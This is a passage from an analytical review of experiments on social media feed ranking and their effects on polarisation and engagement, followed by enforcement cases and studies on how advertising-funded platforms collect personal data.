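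Other users' feeds can also affect people in the experiment. Participants with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. If a friend shared an angry story that the ranking had shown them, the story could reach both groups and reduce the difference between them.

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, used a simulation to estimate what would happen if everyone switched. They fitted it to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022, using retweets of politicians and news outlets by between 7,400 and 9,400 regular users a month. In the model, what a user sees depends on two things:

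**chance of seeing an account's posts ∝ (number of its posts)^γ × ω**

Here ω (omega) is larger for accounts that are popular with people whose past retweets resemble the user's, and γ (gamma) sets how much an account gains from posting often. A second step gives the chance that the user retweets a post they see, based on how often they retweeted that post's account in the previous month. To simulate a chronological feed, the researchers set γ to 1 and set ω to the same value for every account the user had retweeted in the previous month and to zero for all others.

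When everyone received the chronological feed, retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user per month, although they rose in about a third of the months. Each user's attention spread over more accounts, by roughly one extra account if there are 80 to choose from. Segregation, measured by modularity, fell in every simulation, by 0.11 on average. Modularity is high when accounts form clusters whose members share an audience with each other but not with accounts in other clusters. When only a random 10% of users received the chronological feed, modularity fell in 86% of simulations.

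By comparison, simulated videos and prompts that warned people about misinformation left segregation almost unchanged. Pisani and colleagues conclude that changing what people see affects the structure of a debate more than changing how they respond. Part of the difference arises because the warnings affected only untrustworthy sources, while the feed change affected every account.

The simulation shows that audiences could mix more even if surveys found no change in individual attitudes. It does not show that the mixing would reduce hostility, because the model contains retweets and no opinions. It also supports the system-level explanation less than its scale suggests:

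- Politicians and news outlets post exactly what they posted in reality, so the model leaves out the adaptation that Milli and colleagues describe.
- Effects do not pass from one user to another or from one month to the next. The result for the whole debate is therefore the sum of separate changes to each user's feed.
- The simulated ranking steers people towards accounts that similar users like. Removing it would be expected to loosen the clusters.
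- Users cannot start retweeting an account they ignored the month before, although new accounts are central to the effect Gauthier and colleagues found.

To test whether publishers and politicians adapt their posts to a feed algorithm, researchers would have to change the feed for whole communities that mostly talk among themselves, such as countries or language groups, and compare them with others. Publishers and politicians in those communities would then have a reason to adapt.

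### Why a switch does not isolate the engagement target

Like the Twitter audit, these experiments test the whole ranking system, not just its engagement target. Switching to a chronological feed also removes any posts from strangers, demotions of suspected misinformation, limits on repetition and boosts for accounts that the platform's owner likes.

A null result can therefore hide effects that cancel out. If weighting replies raised polarisation by 0.05 SD and demoting misinformation lowered it by 0.05 SD, switching both off would leave polarisation unchanged. The content of the Facebook feeds is consistent with such a mixture. The chronological feed was more civil, possibly because it did not promote posts that drew arguments, but it had more untrustworthy content, possibly because it did not demote misinformation. The experiment cannot confirm this because it did not vary reply weighting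 and demotion separately.

Removing reshares is a more specific change, and Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that removing them shows how optimising for reshares promotes divisive content. But the researchers removed reshared posts from feeds, whereas a company that stopped rewarding reshares would still show some of them.

On X, the effect of an engagement target is hard to separate from the owner's preferences. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the system promotes whatever attracts attention, which in that period happened to be conservative content. This is consistent with posts in the ranked feed having almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological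 feed. However, boosting particular accounts for political reasons would also increase their likes, because more people would see their posts.

Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that found Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. His preferences therefore cannot fully explain that tilt, but the finding does not show how much they added to it in 2023. To measure the effect of the engagement target, researchers would have to change only the weight that the ranking gives to engagement, while keeping the pool of posts and the owner's other rules the same.

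## Experiments that rank feeds by other targets

Researchers have begun to test on real users what happens when a feed ranks posts for something other than engagement, a question that switching ranking off leaves open. They have mostly worked without the platforms' help. Their targets include less partisan hostility, posts that both political sides value, and more accurate beliefs. Some of these rankings reduced affective polarisation slightly. How much engagement fell varied between platforms.

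### How a browser extension re-ranks a feed

When someone opens X on a computer, the company's server sends a batch of posts to the browser, which displays them. A browser extension, a small program that the user installs, can change the batch on the way:

1. The extension catches the posts before the page displays them.
2. It sends their text to the researchers' own server.
3. Language models or other classifiers on that server score each post, for example for hostility to the other party.
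4. The server returns the posts in a new order, and the page shows them as usual.

The control group's posts also go to the ranking server, which returns them in their original order. Both groups therefore wait equally long, so a slower page cannot explain a difference between them.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024) used this method on X. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) extended it to Facebook and Reddit, using a server that could also insert and delete posts.

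The extension handles only the posts that the platform sends, about 50 at a time on X. The platform has already picked most of them for predicted engagement, so these experiments largely add a second target on top of engagement instead of replacing it. The method also doesn't work in phone apps.

### Moving partisan hostility up or down on X

Piccardi and colleagues recruited American Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight things, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and a post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw in the first three days, before the experiment changed anyone's feed.

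For the next seven days, the team ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. One moved hostile posts far down the feed. The other added hostile posts that suited the reader's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

| Compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
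| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Each of the two shifts in the final survey is weak evidence alone, since both confidence intervals almost reach zero. They are more convincing together because separate groups of people moved in opposite directions and the questions asked within the feed produced similar results. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been guessing what the researchers hoped to hear.

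In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, 2025), the changes in anger had disappeared by the final survey. That survey took place only a day after the experiment ended, so it does not show how long the change in warmth lasted.

The experiment shows that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents, but it does not show that an engagement target puts those posts in the feed. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. On this evidence, an engagement target would increase hostility mainly by showing people more political posts.

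### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues wanted to compare several targets over a longer period. They held a competition for new rankings, chose three entries with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 American adults used either their normal feeds or one of these rankings:

- Uprank Bridging moves posts and comments up if they score well for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The scores come from Perspective, a set of text classifiers made by Google's Jigsaw unit, which partly funded this ranking and the next.
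- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracts points for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict what people expect of each party, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
- Diverse Approval replaces posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
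- Add News inserts posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings, matched to topics the user already sees. They make up at most 15% of a user's daily posts.

The ranking that penalises toxicity follows a simple formula:

**score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity**

Here "persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping and language that sets one group against another. In an invented example, a well-argued but furious post scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity. Subtracting half of each of the last two scores from the first gives a total of 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0. A mild post with scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 0.2. Uprank Bridging would put the furious post first, but the version with penalties would put it second.

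The table shows effects relative to the control group, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. The polarisation index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends in each party.

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) | User experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.025 |
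| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.068* |
| Pooled, as reported | −0.027* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* | −0.038* |

All five rankings reduced polarisation, but the differences between them are too small to show which is best. Diverse Approval, which had the smallest estimated effect, is the closest of the five to bridging-based ranking, which favours content valued by people who usually disagree. It used a language model's predictions of what each side would value, so its result is weak evidence about how a ranking based on real approval from both sides would perform.

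The pooled result is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. If the rankings had no effect, a difference this large would still appear about 2% of the time. The team had planned to test ten main outcomes, and a strict adjustment for that many tests would set the threshold for significance at 0.5%. The thermometer gap fell by 1.5 points from an average of about 40, but taken alone that fall is significant only at the 10% level. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X before the experiment, the fall in the index shrank to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant, though the sample was also much smaller.

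Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi's team asked only about warmth towards the other party. Stray's team measured the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which also narrows when people cool towards their own. In the longer experiment, the estimated warming towards the other party and cooling towards people's own were about equally large, and neither was statistically significant separately.

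### Whether the rankings sacrificed engagement

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* claims in its subtitle to reduce polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". Engagement did not fall on X under most of the rankings, but it did fall on Facebook. Participants averaged about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in the monitored browsers. Relative to those averages, the reported changes are roughly 7% less time on Facebook, 11% more on X and 11% less on Reddit.

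For the three platforms combined, the paper reports a fall of 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of nearly 5% to a gain of 0.3%. The result is not significant at the 5% level, but that does not show that there was no loss. A company would care about a 2% loss, which is four times the early fall in watch time when YouTube demoted trashy videos.

The headline figures for time may also cover only the two Perspective rankings, since they match a separate row for those rankings to within 0.001 minutes. A simple average over all five rankings gives smaller changes of −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. Although the average for X is positive, time there clearly fell under Diverse Approval.

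These averages also matter less to a company than the result on its own platform, since Facebook gains nothing when people spend longer on X. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own account of the results, Stray says the researchers don't know why the platforms differed. But several rankings with another purpose got more time from these users than X's own ranking did, so X's ranking was not getting as much as it could have. A platform in that position could reduce polarisation and gain engagement at once.

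The earlier experiment on X found no detectable change in time spent, sessions, likes or reposts, according to the 2024 version of the paper, but the experiment was too small to rule out modest losses. People whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower opened X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 in the control group, a fall of almost 3% that could easily be due to chance.

Neither extension could record phone use. Someone who liked the new feed less could have switched to the app, where the old ranking still applied. The company would then have lost less user time than the extensions measured.

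### An engagement feed built from scratch

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers there can select posts themselves rather than rearrange a company's selection. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to people who post very often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones.

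Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports an experiment in which an engagement feed showed more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed. The largest increases were about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People using the engagement feed also came to see those in their network as more hostile to the other party, though their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. This experiment comes closer than those on X and Facebook to isolating the engagement target, because its engagement feed did not boost an owner's favourites or apply hidden demotions.

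The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. Brady concludes that a platform can become less toxic without becoming less pleasant. A small number of people write much of the toxic content, so a ranking can reduce it without changing most of what users see. The feed combined several changes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of limiting frequent posters from that of filtering toxic text.

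According to research notes on *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the calmer, diversified feed had no significant effect on how much animosity people perceived in their opponents. It did give them a more accurate idea of how acceptable others found toxic posts. The engagement feed made that idea less accurate, but the notes and the university's account differ on whether its users overestimated or underestimated others' tolerance. Bluesky's users lean left, so people on a more politically mixed platform might react differently.

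### User experience, knowledge and accurate beliefs

Stray's team asked participants whether they had recently had a meaningful connection with others on each platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. An index combining the answers worsened by 0.038 SD. This is the experiment's most secure finding, and it would pass the strict adjustment for ten outcomes that the fall in polarisation fails.

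Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline in experience. Both showed people posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow, and news can be depressing. Stray adds that the team had no real cycle of user testing before the launch. A company could probably improve the rankings with practice, but Add News had both the largest estimated fall in polarisation and the largest decline in experience, which suggests that reducing polarisation does conflict to some extent with giving users a good experience.

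The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. Even the Add News ranking did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. The test used five prominent headlines at a time, so it could have missed knowledge of less famous events. Still, the result does not support the hope that reliable sources in a feed will by themselves make people better informed.

Ranking directly for accuracy had more success in a short online experiment. Jason Burton and colleagues describe it in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*. According to University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, 500 American liberals and conservatives first voted on 72 short posts about six political and social topics. Another 1,000 people stated their beliefs on those topics, read a feed of three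 posts and stated their beliefs again. The researchers compared five ways of choosing the posts:

- at random
- by total engagement of any kind
- by approval from the reader's own political side, which they called personalised engagement
- by approval from both liberals and conservatives
- by how much a post was expected to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs

Ranking by personalised engagement left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other method. Showing posts that both sides approved of brought liberals and conservatives closer on some topics, and ranking for accuracy improved factual judgements compared with random or engagement-based selection.

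People also rated the personalised engagement feed as more insightful, although it misled them most. A company that replaced clicks with ratings of how informative a feed seemed might therefore have kept the most misleading of the five feeds. YouTube's satisfaction surveys have the same weakness.

Reading three selected posts in one sitting is very different from scrolling through a feed for months, and people may soon forget what they read. Ranking for accuracy also requires a way to tell which posts bring readers closer to the truth. This is feasible for forecasts that can be checked against later events, but much harder for most political arguments.

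### Small effects at a large scale

The value of a 0.03 SD fall depends on how many people it reaches and how long it lasts. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 thermometer points a year, so Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-point reduction as undoing two and a half years of increase. This comparison does not mean that a feed caused the increase. Other methods of reducing partisan hostility, most of them single sessions, achieve a reduction of 5.4 points on average. However, their effects wear off and someone has to deliver them to each person, whereas a company can change a ranking for everyone and leave it running.

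The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram conflict with this result less than they seem to, because they might not have detected an effect as small as 0.027 SD.

The extension experiment probably understated the effect. Just over half of Stray's participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the team recorded an average of less than nine minutes a day on the three sites. Most of their scrolling probably took place on phones or other platforms, with the usual rankings. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in the browser, and recorded an average of 44 minutes a day there. This greater exposure may explain why one week was enough to produce a shift. But no experiment has tested how the effect grows with exposure, and it could level off quickly.

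The evidence on duration is weaker than "six months" implies. The two Perspective rankings started in early September and the other three in October. The last attitude survey was in mid-January, roughly three to four months in. The published estimate combines that survey with one from the week before the election, when three of the rankings had run for about a month at most, so it does not show whether the effect grew or faded. Nobody surveyed participants after the extension stopped working, and no result shows compounding, although Stray calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and "potentially compounding".

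Many people also dropped out of the study. About 17,000 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 of those answered the January survey. Dropout rates were similar in every group, so attrition probably did not create the difference between them. It does limit whom the result describes, because the team approached more than 250,000 people and those who stayed were willing to let researchers record their feeds for a small payment.

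As in the 2020 experiments, people who write posts had no reason to write differently. Stray expects journalists and politicians to become more constructive if a platform rewards it, which would add to the effect. Journalists and politicians could also learn to satisfy the classifier without becoming more constructive. The team had to drop a classifier for nuance because it responded mostly to comment length. If a platform had used it for everyone, people could have gained reach by padding their posts.

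### How a classifier decides what is prosocial

Unlike an engagement target, each of these alternatives requires a judgement about which posts are good. Perspective defines moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the author's ethical values. An angry post about a real injustice can therefore lose as many points as one about an invented injustice. Reducing hostility this way may also make it harder for people with a legitimate grievance to be heard.

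The classifiers' accuracy varies as well. Piccardi and colleagues used a model whose scores closely matched human judgements. Nobody had systematically checked whether the posts GPT-4o-mini chose for Diverse Approval appealed to both parties. Challenging Stereotypes used quality thresholds that its designers set by looking at posts and deciding which were suitable. Chenyan Jia, a co-author of the experiment on hostile posts, told Northeastern University that her team, concerned about censorship, removed no posts. But readers who stop scrolling early will not see a post that has been moved far enough down.

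*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tests a feed whose target users choose themselves. A language model scores posts for the same 19 values as in the study of X's feed, and each user decides how much weight each value gets. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants had to tell a feed built on their chosen values from their normal engagement feed.

People could recognise their own value-based feed, but this became harder as they combined more values, until the difficulty levelled off. The experiments did not test whether such feeds change attitudes or how long people would keep using them. Giving people control over their feeds also does not solve the problem of harm to others, since many people in the Twitter audit were happy to see attacks on their opponents.

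## Privacy on advertising-funded platforms: enforcement cases and data experiments

A platform can favour civil posts in its feed by analysing mainly their text, but if its target depends on predicting what each person will click on or buy, it benefits from collecting personal data.

Platforms funded by advertising have at least three targets that reward collecting personal data. A target for user growth rewards gathering people's address books and suggesting acquaintances to them. An engagement target rewards keeping a profile of what each person does in the app. A target for advertising revenue rewards tracking people on other companies' websites, where they do most of their buying.

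### Growth and address books

A social network is more useful to newcomers who find people they know there. If a new user uploads their phone contacts, the platform can suggest those people as friends and invite the ones who haven't joined. It can also suggest people who appear in the same address books. Each upload helps the platform grow, but also gives it the names and numbers of people who never agreed to share them.

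In June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president, defended the company's growth methods in an internal memo. He wrote that anything that connected more people more often was in effect good, even if someone died in a terrorist attack coordinated on Facebook's tools. "That's why all the work we do in growth is justified," he wrote, including "questionable contact importing practices". In the text that Entrepreneur published, he also called connecting people "perhaps the only area where the metrics do tell the true story", treating the metric as the goal itself and making no allowance for what it left out.

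The memo leaked in March 2018. NDTV reports that Bosworth confirmed it was authentic and that Zuckerberg said he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it. Fortune's *Facebook Employees Are Reportedly Deleting Controversial Internal Messages* (2018) quotes Bosworth as saying that he "didn't agree with" the post even when he wrote it and had meant to start a debate.

Bosworth wrote the memo for colleagues, and a provocation about "questionable" methods would have made little sense to them if no such methods existed. But he did not describe the methods or record a decision to adopt them. The memo is also not a regulator's finding, and it led to no penalty of its own.

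### Engagement and behavioural profiles

An engagement target makes a long history of each user valuable. *The Editor and the Algorithm* studies a news site's home page where an algorithm filled one slot for some readers and editors filled it for others. It reports that the algorithm raised clicks on the slot by about 4% on average. With little personal data, the algorithm got fewer clicks than the editors did, but readers with 50 recorded visits clicked 18.5% more. A site that deleted its records after a few visits would therefore have got more clicks by leaving the choice to its editors.

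*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (USC Marshall, 2023) describes a much larger test, which Tianshu Sun and his co-authors ran with the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba on 555,800 customers. About half saw the usual home page, with recommendations based on their demographics and their past browsing, clicks and purchases. The other half saw a home page whose recommendations used none of this data.

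Without personal data, the share of recommendations that people clicked on fell by 75%. The other losses varied with the size of the seller, according to the business school CKGSB (2024).

| Change without personal data | All sellers | Small and medium sellers | Leading sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | −34% | −54% | −27% |
| Value of sales | −81% | −90% | −79% |

The number of different products on the home page fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and 1,000 products from leading brands filled 90% of the places. According to USC Marshall's summary, large merchants were not significantly affected, which seems inconsistent with a 79% fall in their sales. Browsing and purchases fell most among women, new users and people in smaller cities and towns.

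These losses are so large partly because the experiment removed all personal data from the recommendations at once. It did not measure what Alibaba would lose by keeping less of it. A home page designed to work without personal data could also show a wider range of products than this one did. The experiment changed only the home page, and shoppers who see nothing of interest there can still use the search box, so the result does not mean that a privacy law would cost Alibaba four-fifths of its total sales.

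### Advertising and purchases on other sites

Meta's advertising business is the clearest case of a target determining which data a company needs. An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram must choose what Meta should maximise, such as clicks or purchases. Meta can see clicks on its own apps, but to maximise purchases it needs to know what people buy elsewhere. It usually learns this through a pixel, a few lines of code on a shop's website that report each purchase to Meta.

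Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, measured what advertisers gain from choosing purchases. They used 70,909 live campaigns during one week in autumn 2021, and did the following for each:

1. Meta set aside two random groups of users, each with 5% of the campaign's audience and 5% of its budget.
2. In one group it aimed the advertisements at people likely to buy. In the other it aimed them at people likely to click.
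3. In both groups it withheld the advertisement from a random tenth of users. Comparing their purchases with everyone else's showed how many customers the advertisement had actually won.

The median campaign won 26.2 extra customers per $1,000 spent when it aimed at purchases. The median loss from aiming at clicks instead was 6.2 customers per $1,000, which would leave 20. The cost of each extra customer would therefore rise 31%, from about $38 to $50.

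About a tenth of campaigns would have won more customers by optimising for clicks instead of purchases. Wernerfelt and colleagues think this is because Meta's system targets people who are likely to buy, including some who would have bought anyway. Like clicks, predicted purchases are a proxy for the purchases that an advertisement causes.

The median advertiser spent $1,259 a week, enough for 33 extra customers at $38.16 each. Winning the same 33 without the tracking data, at $49.93 each, would cost about $1,650, so by this rough estimate the data would be worth up to $390 a week to that business. Around four million advertiser accounts had run campaigns of this kind in the previous three months. The owner of each account had a reason to install a pixel, even with no particular interest in watching people.

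The value of off-site data may be higher, because Meta could not remove every trace of them from the predictions in the click group. The experiment also covers only the case where one advertiser gives up the data while its competitors keep them. If all of them stopped, advertising prices would probably change, and platforms would look for other ways to target advertisements. In slides from 2023, Wernerfelt and colleagues give the example of moving shopping onto the platform. Meta would then see the purchases without tracking anyone elsewhere, so a ban on tracking across sites could leave it with just as much information.

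Two of the four researchers worked at Meta at the time. The company could review the paper for confidential information but could not block publication over its findings.

*The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* finds that the most valuable kind of data for websites is a user ID, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same person again. Browsing history, which most users consider intrusive, adds only a little. Publishers could apparently give it up at little cost, although an ID also lets a company link one record to another.

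### Benefits to users and small businesses

Companies often argue that personalisation helps people find things they want and helps small firms find customers. The Alibaba experiment supports this. Without personal data, the home page filled with famous brands, and small sellers lost the largest share of their sales.

Meta's experiment is less clear on small firms. Wernerfelt and colleagues report that losing off-site data hurts small advertisers more, because the median small advertiser would win 17.6 fewer customers per $1,000, compared with 3.8 fewer for a large one. But small advertisers also started with far more customers per dollar, so their cost per customer would rise by 28%, compared with 39% for large advertisers. Wernerfelt and colleagues prefer the absolute figures because the percentages combine two separate medians. Both comparisons are legitimate, and a small firm on a tight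 budget may care most about how many customers it loses.

The benefit to users is harder to establish. Per dollar spent, advertisements that used off-site data won more customers who were still buying six months later. This suggests that people were happy with their purchases, but it could also mean that the same firms kept showing them advertisements. The researchers did not ask users in either experiment what they would give up to avoid the tracking, so the results explain why companies collect the data but cannot show whether the collection is worth it overall.

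### Security phone numbers used for advertising

Many businesses hold their customers' phone numbers and email addresses. If a platform has the same details, it can find those customers among its users and show them the business's advertisements. A phone number that someone provides to protect an account is therefore also useful for selling advertising.

Between May 2013 and September 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses with prompts such as "Safeguard your account", according to The Record's *Twitter apologizes for abusing user security information after $150 million FTC settlement*. Twitter then used these details in two advertising services, Tailored Audiences and Partner Audiences. EPIC's *FTC Penalizes Twitter for Deceptively Using User Data* (2022) reports that more than 140 million people had provided their details.

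The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, charged Twitter with deception and with breaking a 2011 order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, about $1.07 per person affected. The 2022 order also bans Twitter from profiting from the data, the FTC announced. Twitter apologised, and its chief privacy officer said that some of the data "may have been inadvertently used for advertising", according to the Free Speech Project's *Twitter pays $150 million settlement for breaking privacy rules*. A court entered the order on 26 May 2022. *Twitter's $150M FTC penalty over 2FA phone numbers*, an entry in Gupta's (2022) directory of technology fines, lists the penalty as paid.

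The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, said that the practice had boosted Twitter's "primary source of revenue" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2022). This does not prove that anyone misused the numbers to meet a revenue target. But even if the practice was a mistake, as Twitter said, the target may help to explain why it lasted six years. Staff who watch revenue will usually investigate a fault that lowers it, but they have much less reason to look for one that raises it.

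Facebook had done something similar. According to the complaint against it, quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order*, between November 2015 and March 2018 it asked for phone numbers for two-factor authentication (an extra check at login) without properly disclosing that it would also use them for advertising.

The FTC (2019) accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 order by deceiving users about how much control they had over their personal information. The Department of Justice (2019) added in its court filing that Facebook had implied to about 60 million users that facial recognition was off until they turned it on, when it was on by default. Facebook settled for $5 billion, the largest civil penalty in any FTC case. Grit Daily's *Facebook Agrees to Settle Privacy Allegations With Record-Breaking $5 Billion Fine* quotes the company as saying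 the agreement would require "a fundamental shift in the way we approach our work". A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020, so the charges were never tested at trial.

### The European case against "pay or consent"

In November 2023 Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union a choice between agreeing to the use of their personal data for advertising and paying a monthly subscription for a version without advertisements.

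The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, requires companies like Meta to get consent before combining people's personal data across services. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) explains that anyone who refuses must have access to a less personalised but equivalent version. On 23 April 2025 the Commission found that Meta had not offered such a version and fined it €200 million. According to Barczentewicz's *A First Take on the European Commission’s DMA Decision Against Meta*, the decision covers only March to November 2024 because Meta then added a free option with "less personalised ads".

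Meta asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision in July 2025, and Gupta, in *Meta's €200M DMA fine over 'pay or consent'*, lists the case as still under appeal. After the Commission warned of daily fines, Meta changed its offer again and promised to let users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less. The European Commission (2025) called this the first such choice on Meta's social networks. The new screens appeared in January 2026, and the paid version remains available.

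In *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, objects that Meta first asks users to choose between paying and seeing advertisements, and tells only those who accept advertisements that a less personalised version exists. People who choose that version also get "ad breaks" that interrupt their browsing. BEUC argues that Meta does not have to interrupt people just because it has less data. That is technically true, but Meta has a commercial reason to do it. If less personalised advertisements bring in fewer customers, advertisers will pay less for each advertisement, and Meta can recover some of the lost revenue by making people look at advertisements for longer.

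BEUC has complained about the model since 2023, so it is a party to the dispute, but the order of the screens and the ad breaks are easy to check. The same default carries over from the previous version of the screens, in which BEUC believes most users never reached the choice about personalisation.

The General Court of the European Union has meanwhile ruled on an earlier dispute about whether Meta needed consent. On 9 December 2026 it upheld a 2023 decision by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators. The Board had required a ban on Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram data for behavioural advertising where Meta relied on its contract with users or on its "legitimate interests". According to the court's *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), the judges found that personalised advertisements were not indispensable to providing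 a social network, and that Meta had failed to show that less intrusive means would not be enough. Meta can still appeal on points of law.

The experiments fit the judges' distinction between what is profitable and what is necessary. Without the data, the cost of winning a customer rose by 31%, which is a strong reason to want the data, but advertisers could still reach customers.

### When one person's data reveal another's

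Consent has a further weakness when one person's data also reveals information about others. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a market in which a platform buys such data from users.

In an invented example, a platform would gain €10 from knowing Ana well and €10 from knowing Ben well. Ana minds losing her privacy about as much as losing €2, while Ben minds it as much as losing €20. If their data are unrelated, Ana sells hers for between €2 and €10. Ben keeps his, because he would want at least €20 for data worth €10 to the platform.

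Now suppose that Ana and Ben are brother and sister, and that Ana's data let the platform guess most of what Ben wants to hide. The guess is worth €8 to the platform and costs Ben €19 in lost privacy. Because Ben has little left to protect, selling his own data would cost him only €1 more. It would bring the platform another €2, so he sells too, for between €1 and €2.

| | Unrelated data | Ana's data reveal Ben |
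|---|---|---|
| Who sells | Ana | Ana and Ben |
| Lowest price Ben would accept | €20 | €1 |
| Value to the platform | €10 | €20 |
| Ana's loss of privacy | €2 | €2 |
| Ben's loss of privacy | €0 | €20 |
| Value minus losses | €8 | −€2 |

The payments do not affect the last row because they only move money from the platform to the users. Both sales are voluntary, but the platform and the two users together end up €2 worse off than if nobody could sell data. An observer who treated Ben's price as a revealed preference would also wrongly conclude that he hardly cares about privacy, which he values at €20.

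Acemoglu and colleagues show that this mechanism lowers the price of data and leads people to share too much. They also identify conditions under which closing the market would make people better off overall. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. In the example, Ben could move to a rival that collects nothing, but Ana's data would still reveal information about him. They propose having an intermediary process the data before the platform receives them. If it could remove what Ana's data reveal about Ben, the total would return to €8.

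The argument depends on how much people lose when other people's data reveal information about them. If Ben's loss were €10 instead of €20, the total in the last column would be a gain of €8. Overlapping data can also benefit people, as when a shop uses one customer's purchases to recommend something that a similar customer enjoys. The model shows that a low price for data is poor evidence that people don't mind sharing them, but measuring what they do mind requires other evidence.

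Uploaded address books are the simplest real example of one person disclosing another's data. A user can upload a contact's phone number without the contact's knowledge, and a consent screen that only the user sees cannot protect the contact.

### Harm from the target, from deception and from weak security

Some privacy failures at these companies do not come from an optimisation target. One way to tell which do is to ask whether the harm would remain if the company kept the data safe and told users the truth about it.

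The FTC's 2019 order required Facebook to encrypt users' passwords. Leaving passwords unprotected doesn't increase clicks, growth or advertising sales, so a company with any optimisation target could have made this security mistake. The misuse of phone numbers that users gave for security involved both deception and Facebook's optimisation target. Honest notices would have removed the deception and led some users to refuse, but the company would still have wanted the numbers for advertising.

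Under "pay or consent", Meta openly asked users for permission to use their data. BEUC calls Meta's descriptions vague and one-sided, but even clear descriptions would have left users without a free version that used less of their data. The harm the Commission identified therefore comes mainly from how Meta earns money.

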